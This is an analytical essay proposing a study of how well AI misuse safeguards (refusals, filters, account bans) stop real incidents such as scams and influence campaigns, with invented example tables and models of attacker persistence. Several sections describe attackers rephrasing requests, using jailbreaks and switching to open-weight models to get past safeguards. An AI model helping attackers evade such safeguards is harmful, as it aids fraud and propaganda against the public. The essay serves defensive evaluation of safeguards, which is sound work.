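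Information about losses is scarce and often comes from the attackers. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam that used ChatGPT. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. A study would therefore probably have to sort most incidents into broad bands of severity instead of adding up dollar losses.

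The record of smart-contract attacks was also incomplete. Chaliasos and colleagues studied 127 attacks that cost $2.33 billion, about 36% of the $6.45 billion they cite as an estimate of all losses from such attacks. AI misuse has no estimated total, so a catalogue of its incidents can't be compared with one.

### Whether misuse has a flaw to find

*Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026), an August post for the AI Incident Database, argues that many AI harms depend on how a model is used. A hiring model trained on biased records is working as trained, and it causes harm only when an employer uses it to choose staff. Inspecting the model "at rest", without that context, would reveal nothing broken. By contrast, a smart contract with a reentrancy flaw is unsafe from the day of its release, even if nobody attacks it.

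This argument covers only incidents that don't involve security, and misuse may or may not count as a security matter. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a talk at a US government workshop in May, McGregor said that "misuse maps to security in the presence of guardrails". On this view, it is a security incident when a company's model answers a request it is not supposed to answer. A model that writes phishing emails against its developer's rules would then have a flaw that a tester could find before any criminal does.

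Some misuse involves requests that look harmless. OpenAI's report also describes scammers who posed as lawyers and offered to recover money for earlier fraud victims. They most often asked for translations of messages to and from their targets. Translation breaks no rule, and only the scammers' purpose made these requests harmful. A study should therefore separate requests that are clearly forbidden from those that are harmful only in context.

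Kornilova and colleagues also describe a way to find past incidents relevant to a particular system. Searching by product name works badly because a popular model collects incidents from many unrelated uses, and a relevant incident may have involved a different model. Trustible, which sells AI governance software and sponsors the database, instead compares what the systems are for. From each incident report, a language model writes a short statement of the AI system's purpose, as someone might have written it before anything went wrong. It writes a similar statement for each system a company uses. Software then converts the statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for close matches. A company with an AI coding assistant might find an incident in which another firm's assistant produced unlicensed code.

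Trustible built this to help companies avoid repeating known harms, but it could also help a misuse study find a legitimate use that resembles each incident. For example, the Cambodian romance scam appeared to be writing friendly messages to a dating service's customers, which a real dating service also does. In its post, Trustible gives no accuracy figures and warns that the language model may misdescribe an incident, so a person should check each match.

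### A study in seven steps

1. Freeze the safeguards. The researchers record the versions of the model and filters, their settings, and the rules for suspending accounts. They also publish their analysis plan before they see any results. A developer that keeps old versions can start immediately by testing last year's safeguards on this year's incidents.

2. Choose incidents that the developer learned of after the freeze. In a test by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, a jailbreak detector that never received updates went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% within nine months. The publication date of an incident is not a safe guide. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from as early as December 2025, so the company could have updated its safeguards months before the public heard of a case.

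3. Reconstruct the requests, using the originals if they exist. If not, the researchers can borrow the rules that Wang and colleagues used for ROGUE-AI. A "claim card" ties each element of a rebuilt incident to a sentence in the published report, neutral defaults fill the gaps, and a rebuild fails if it adds a hint or pressure that the report doesn't mention. Wording matters even more for misuse, because a writer who makes the criminal purpose obvious makes the request easy to block. At least two people should therefore rebuild each incident independently.

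4. Run each layer of safeguards separately, then all of them together. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest testing account bans on their own, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts have less time to look for other weaknesses. In their design, the system tells a red-teamer when it would have closed the account and adds a time penalty. A second team works out how long the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts after a ban. The researchers should also record how much useful help the attacker got before the first block.

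5. Pair each incident with a similar legitimate use. A scammer's request for a reply in the style of a lawyer might go with the same request from a law firm. A good safeguard stops the first and allows the second. These pairs do the same job as ROGUE-AI's matched controls.

6. Report coverage by kind of misuse and by severity, next to the false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues set a limit on the false positive rate and then compare how much misuse each monitor catches. They avoid F1 scores because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark. Their limit of 10% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, so a developer would need a much stricter one.

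7. Run the same frozen safeguards on public benchmarks and check whether the scores predict coverage. This step needs results from about 30 safeguards to give even a rough answer.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer freezes system X on 1 January and finds 40 misuse operations over the next year. Researchers rebuild all 40 and pair each with a legitimate use. They count an operation as stopped only if it was blocked before the attacker got substantial help.

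| Kind of misuse | Operations | Stopped by refusals or filters | Stopped only by account monitoring | Missed | Coverage | Legitimate uses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 50% | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Hacking | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Propaganda | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 25% | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| All | 40 | 13 | 8 | 19 | 53% | 6 of 40 (15%) |

Testing only the model and its filters would have given 33% coverage instead of 53%. X does best on hacking, but it blocks a quarter of the legitimate security work that resembles hacking. If five of the 40 operations were severe and X stopped only one of them, its coverage of severe misuse would be 20%.

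The false positive rate of 15% applies only to legitimate uses that closely resemble misuse. On a random sample of ordinary requests, the rate might be 0.1%. A study should report both rates, because the first matters to people such as security researchers and the second to everyone else.

The researchers then run two more systems on the same 40 pairs.

| System | Benchmark score | Operations stopped | Legitimate uses blocked |
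|---|---|---|---|
| X | 94% | 21 of 40 (53%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Y | 90% | 26 of 40 (65%) | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Y with relaxed filters | 84% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Z | 86% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |

With its usual settings, Y stops the most operations, but only by blocking far more legitimate work. When the researchers relax Y's filters until it blocks as many legitimate uses as X does, it stops fewer operations than X or Z. Z stops more operations than X and blocks less legitimate work, although its benchmark score is eight points lower than X's.

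Z's lead over X could easily be luck. If Z stopped seven operations that X missed, and X stopped four that Z missed, two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 55% of the time. Three systems are also too few to show whether the benchmark predicts coverage.

### Attackers who rephrase their requests

A recorded attack shows what an attacker typed to get past the old safeguards. An attacker facing new safeguards would try something else, so replaying the original requests can greatly overstate protection. Wang and colleagues found this when they altered their attacks.

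Clymer and colleagues offer the best answer to this problem, which is to measure how much time a safeguard costs an attacker. Red-teamers receive a set of harmful requests that represent one route to serious harm, and the developer records how long they take to get each one answered. Suppose an attacker needs answers to r requests and could use Q answers a day if there were no safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then:

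time needed = r ÷ Q + E(r)

In a hypothetical case, an attacker who needs 60 answers and gets three a day would take 20 days without safeguards, or 60 days if the safeguards add 40. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth for 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all 60 answers by 80%, even though a patient attacker can get past every safeguard.

To turn this into an estimate of harm, Clymer and colleagues average over how long attackers are willing to persist:

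expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attacker succeeds after spending time t, and f(t) describes how many attackers would spend that long. Safeguards lower p(t) by making each stage of the plan take longer. The developer calculates the harm with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds.

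Most of these numbers come from expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They designed it to model novices who need weeks to cause large-scale harm, so it doesn't suit state-backed groups or harms that take only a few requests. The time safeguards add can also fall sharply if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on any request. In their illustrative simulation, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after such a jailbreak appeared, so they recommend continuous red teaming and a fix within a month.

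An incident study can use the simpler half of this method without guessing how long attackers would keep trying. Red-teamers would try to achieve each attacker's goal, and the researchers would report coverage after the first attempt, after an hour and after a day.

### Attackers who switch to another model

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister later that month. The plan included sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what OpenAI says was clearly the same campaign. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI thinks the operators probably used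 Chinese models on their own computers instead.

An incident study that counted only blocked requests would score that refusal as a success, but the campaign went ahead. The campaign also seems to have achieved very little, so there may have been little harm to prevent. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

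Organised groups may switch between models often. OpenAI's October 2025 report found that attackers increasingly appeared to be using several models. But many people who misuse AI are less determined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of open-weight releases, finds that removable safeguards can be worth having if they deter enough opportunistic misuse to outweigh the inconvenience to legitimate users. It doesn't measure how many people the safeguards deter.

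Researchers can at least check whether an attacker could have used another model. They would send the rebuilt requests to the best open-weight model available at the time of the incident and compare the answers. Suppose that model would have given equally useful help in 12 of the 21 operations that system X stopped. If every attacker in those 12 operations had switched to it, X would have stopped nine of the 40 operations (23%). If none had, X would have stopped all 21 (53%). Reporting both figures is more honest than reporting only the second, which assumes that no attacker would switch.

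### Blocked requests and prevented harm

An attacker may also succeed without any AI, or fail even with its help. The harm that a block prevents is therefore:

(chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × damage

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured a difference of this kind in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the participants worked with a harmless one. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

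Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. A benchmark of dangerous biology questions might have counted many of the models' answers as safeguard failures, but in this trial those answers did not measurably increase how many people finished.

The trial was too small to show that the models made no difference. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Blocking the models could therefore have prevented anywhere from 0 to 11 successes per 100 novices.

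There were also signs of a modest benefit from the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that having a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

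Later models may help novices more. The trial also made the work easier than an attacker would find it, because it supplied the laboratory and the materials. Biology is a special case because it demands manual skill that a chatbot can't easily teach, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A fraudster, by contrast, can send a convincing email almost as soon as a model writes it, so blocking a request may prevent more harm in fraud than in biology.

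The trial also gives reason to be cautious about expert estimates like those Clymer and colleagues rely on. Before the results were known, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both rates, and the trial did not find the large benefit they expected from the model.

### Safeguards trained on the reported cases

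The date hold-out removes most, but not all, of the advantage a safeguard has on cases its developers have already seen. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a probable Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier ban. If a returning group reuses its old scripts, an incident from after the freeze may be nearly identical to one from before it. Researchers should therefore identify returning groups and report their incidents separately.

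They can also compare the safeguard's coverage of incidents from before and after the freeze. If it stops 85% of older incidents and 53% of newer ones, its record on the older ones doesn't reliably predict how many future incidents it will stop. Some of that gap would come from training on known cases and some from attackers changing their methods. Developers need to allow for both when estimating how well the safeguard will work next year.

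Red teaming can have the same problem if a developer trains its safeguards on the testers' attacks and then has the same people test them again. Clymer and colleagues would allow this training only as part of the routine patching the developer also does after release.

### Attempts missing from the catalogue

A catalogue of past incidents leaves out the attempts that safeguards stopped and the misuse that nobody noticed. *The Agent Incident Registry*, which collects public reports of failures by AI agents, therefore warns against using its records to calculate attack success rates or rank companies.

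Developers can recover many of the stopped attempts, for example by running a new safeguard silently alongside the existing one and logging what the new one would have blocked. The log then includes attempts that the existing safeguard stopped, which a catalogue of successful misuse would omit.

Misuse that nobody noticed is harder to count, but two separate lists of incidents can give a rough estimate, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a company's monitoring finds 60 operations, victims and outside investigators find 30, and 20 are on both lists. The company found two-thirds of the outsiders' cases. If it also found two-thirds of all cases, there were about 90 in total. The two lists contain 70 different operations, so about 20 went unnoticed. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an operation more or less likely to be on the other. Careful attackers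 probably avoid both, so the true number is likely to be higher.

### Private and dangerous logs

Piet and colleagues say that the most accurate way to test a jailbreak detector would be on AI companies' own traffic, but that privacy restrictions make this infeasible, so they built a public dataset instead. These restrictions hinder the companies themselves much less, and the study could be run inside those companies.

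The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024), a US non-profit, suggested two ways to give researchers access to chat logs. In a data clean room, researchers run their analysis inside a controlled system and take away only the results. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results so that nobody can work out whether a particular person's data was included. Clean rooms would suit an incident study better. Noise that changes a count by three or four hardly matters in a total of 400 incidents, but it could make the result for a category with eight incidents meaningless.

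Some logs are dangerous as well as private, because anyone who reads a request that got useful help with a weapon could reuse it to get the same help. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that real cases of biological misuse are rare and that government and industry have no established channel for sharing them. With so few cases, no incident study could give a useful coverage figure for biological weapons, so developers will have to rely on stress tests and on trials like the one by Hong and colleagues.

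### Who could run the study

An AI company could carry out most of the steps now, because it has the logs, the old versions of its safeguards and the accounts it banned. But it would be grading itself, and could decide which incidents to count and whether to publish a bad result. It also couldn't compare many systems unless its competitors agreed to run the same attacks.

A government institute would be more independent. The UK AI Security Institute has relevant expertise, and three of Clymer's five co-authors on the safety-case paper work there. But companies may hesitate to give a government their users' conversations or a record of their own failures.

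The third option is a trusted body that several companies share. The closest example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues. According to its *Progress Update*, members already share jailbreak collections and threat information in confidence. They have used this exchange to develop evaluation datasets for requests that could have legitimate or harmful purposes, and they plan a pilot with companies outside the group. Companies could share much of the material an incident study needs in the same way. But the study would score the safeguards of the forum's own members, so someone else should do the scoring.

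On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a newer draft plan with a wider membership, including contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat. It proposes a confidential exchange for reports of AI security incidents and near misses, following the example of NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. The exchange would be neutral between companies and could publish reusable tests based on the reports, which is close to the reconstruction step above. The announcement leaves open whether fraud or propaganda by a chatbot's users would count as a security incident.

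Legal risk could limit what companies contribute. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan does not formally protect companies that disclose damaging details, although an NVIDIA executive said there had been very little pushback. A Frontier Model Forum issue brief (2026) calls for clearer protections for companies that share information. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* identifies competition law as another source of uncertainty.

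Researchers have asked for similar resources. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends curated datasets of real incidents, ways to share them without exposing private data, and an organisation dedicated to this work. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models. It found that existing reporting channels are hard to locate, that they collect incompatible information, and that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Flaw reports aren't misuse incidents, but dated jailbreak reports would help researchers test safeguards only on attacks that are new to those safeguards.

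Several organizations could also share the work. An independent body would choose the incidents, write the reconstructions and supply the scoring software. Each company would run the test on its own frozen safeguards and release only the counts, and a government institute would check that the company had run the test properly. Fraud would be a sensible place to start because it is common, a leaked request for a scam email would do little damage, and victims' reports provide some evidence of losses independent of the scammers.
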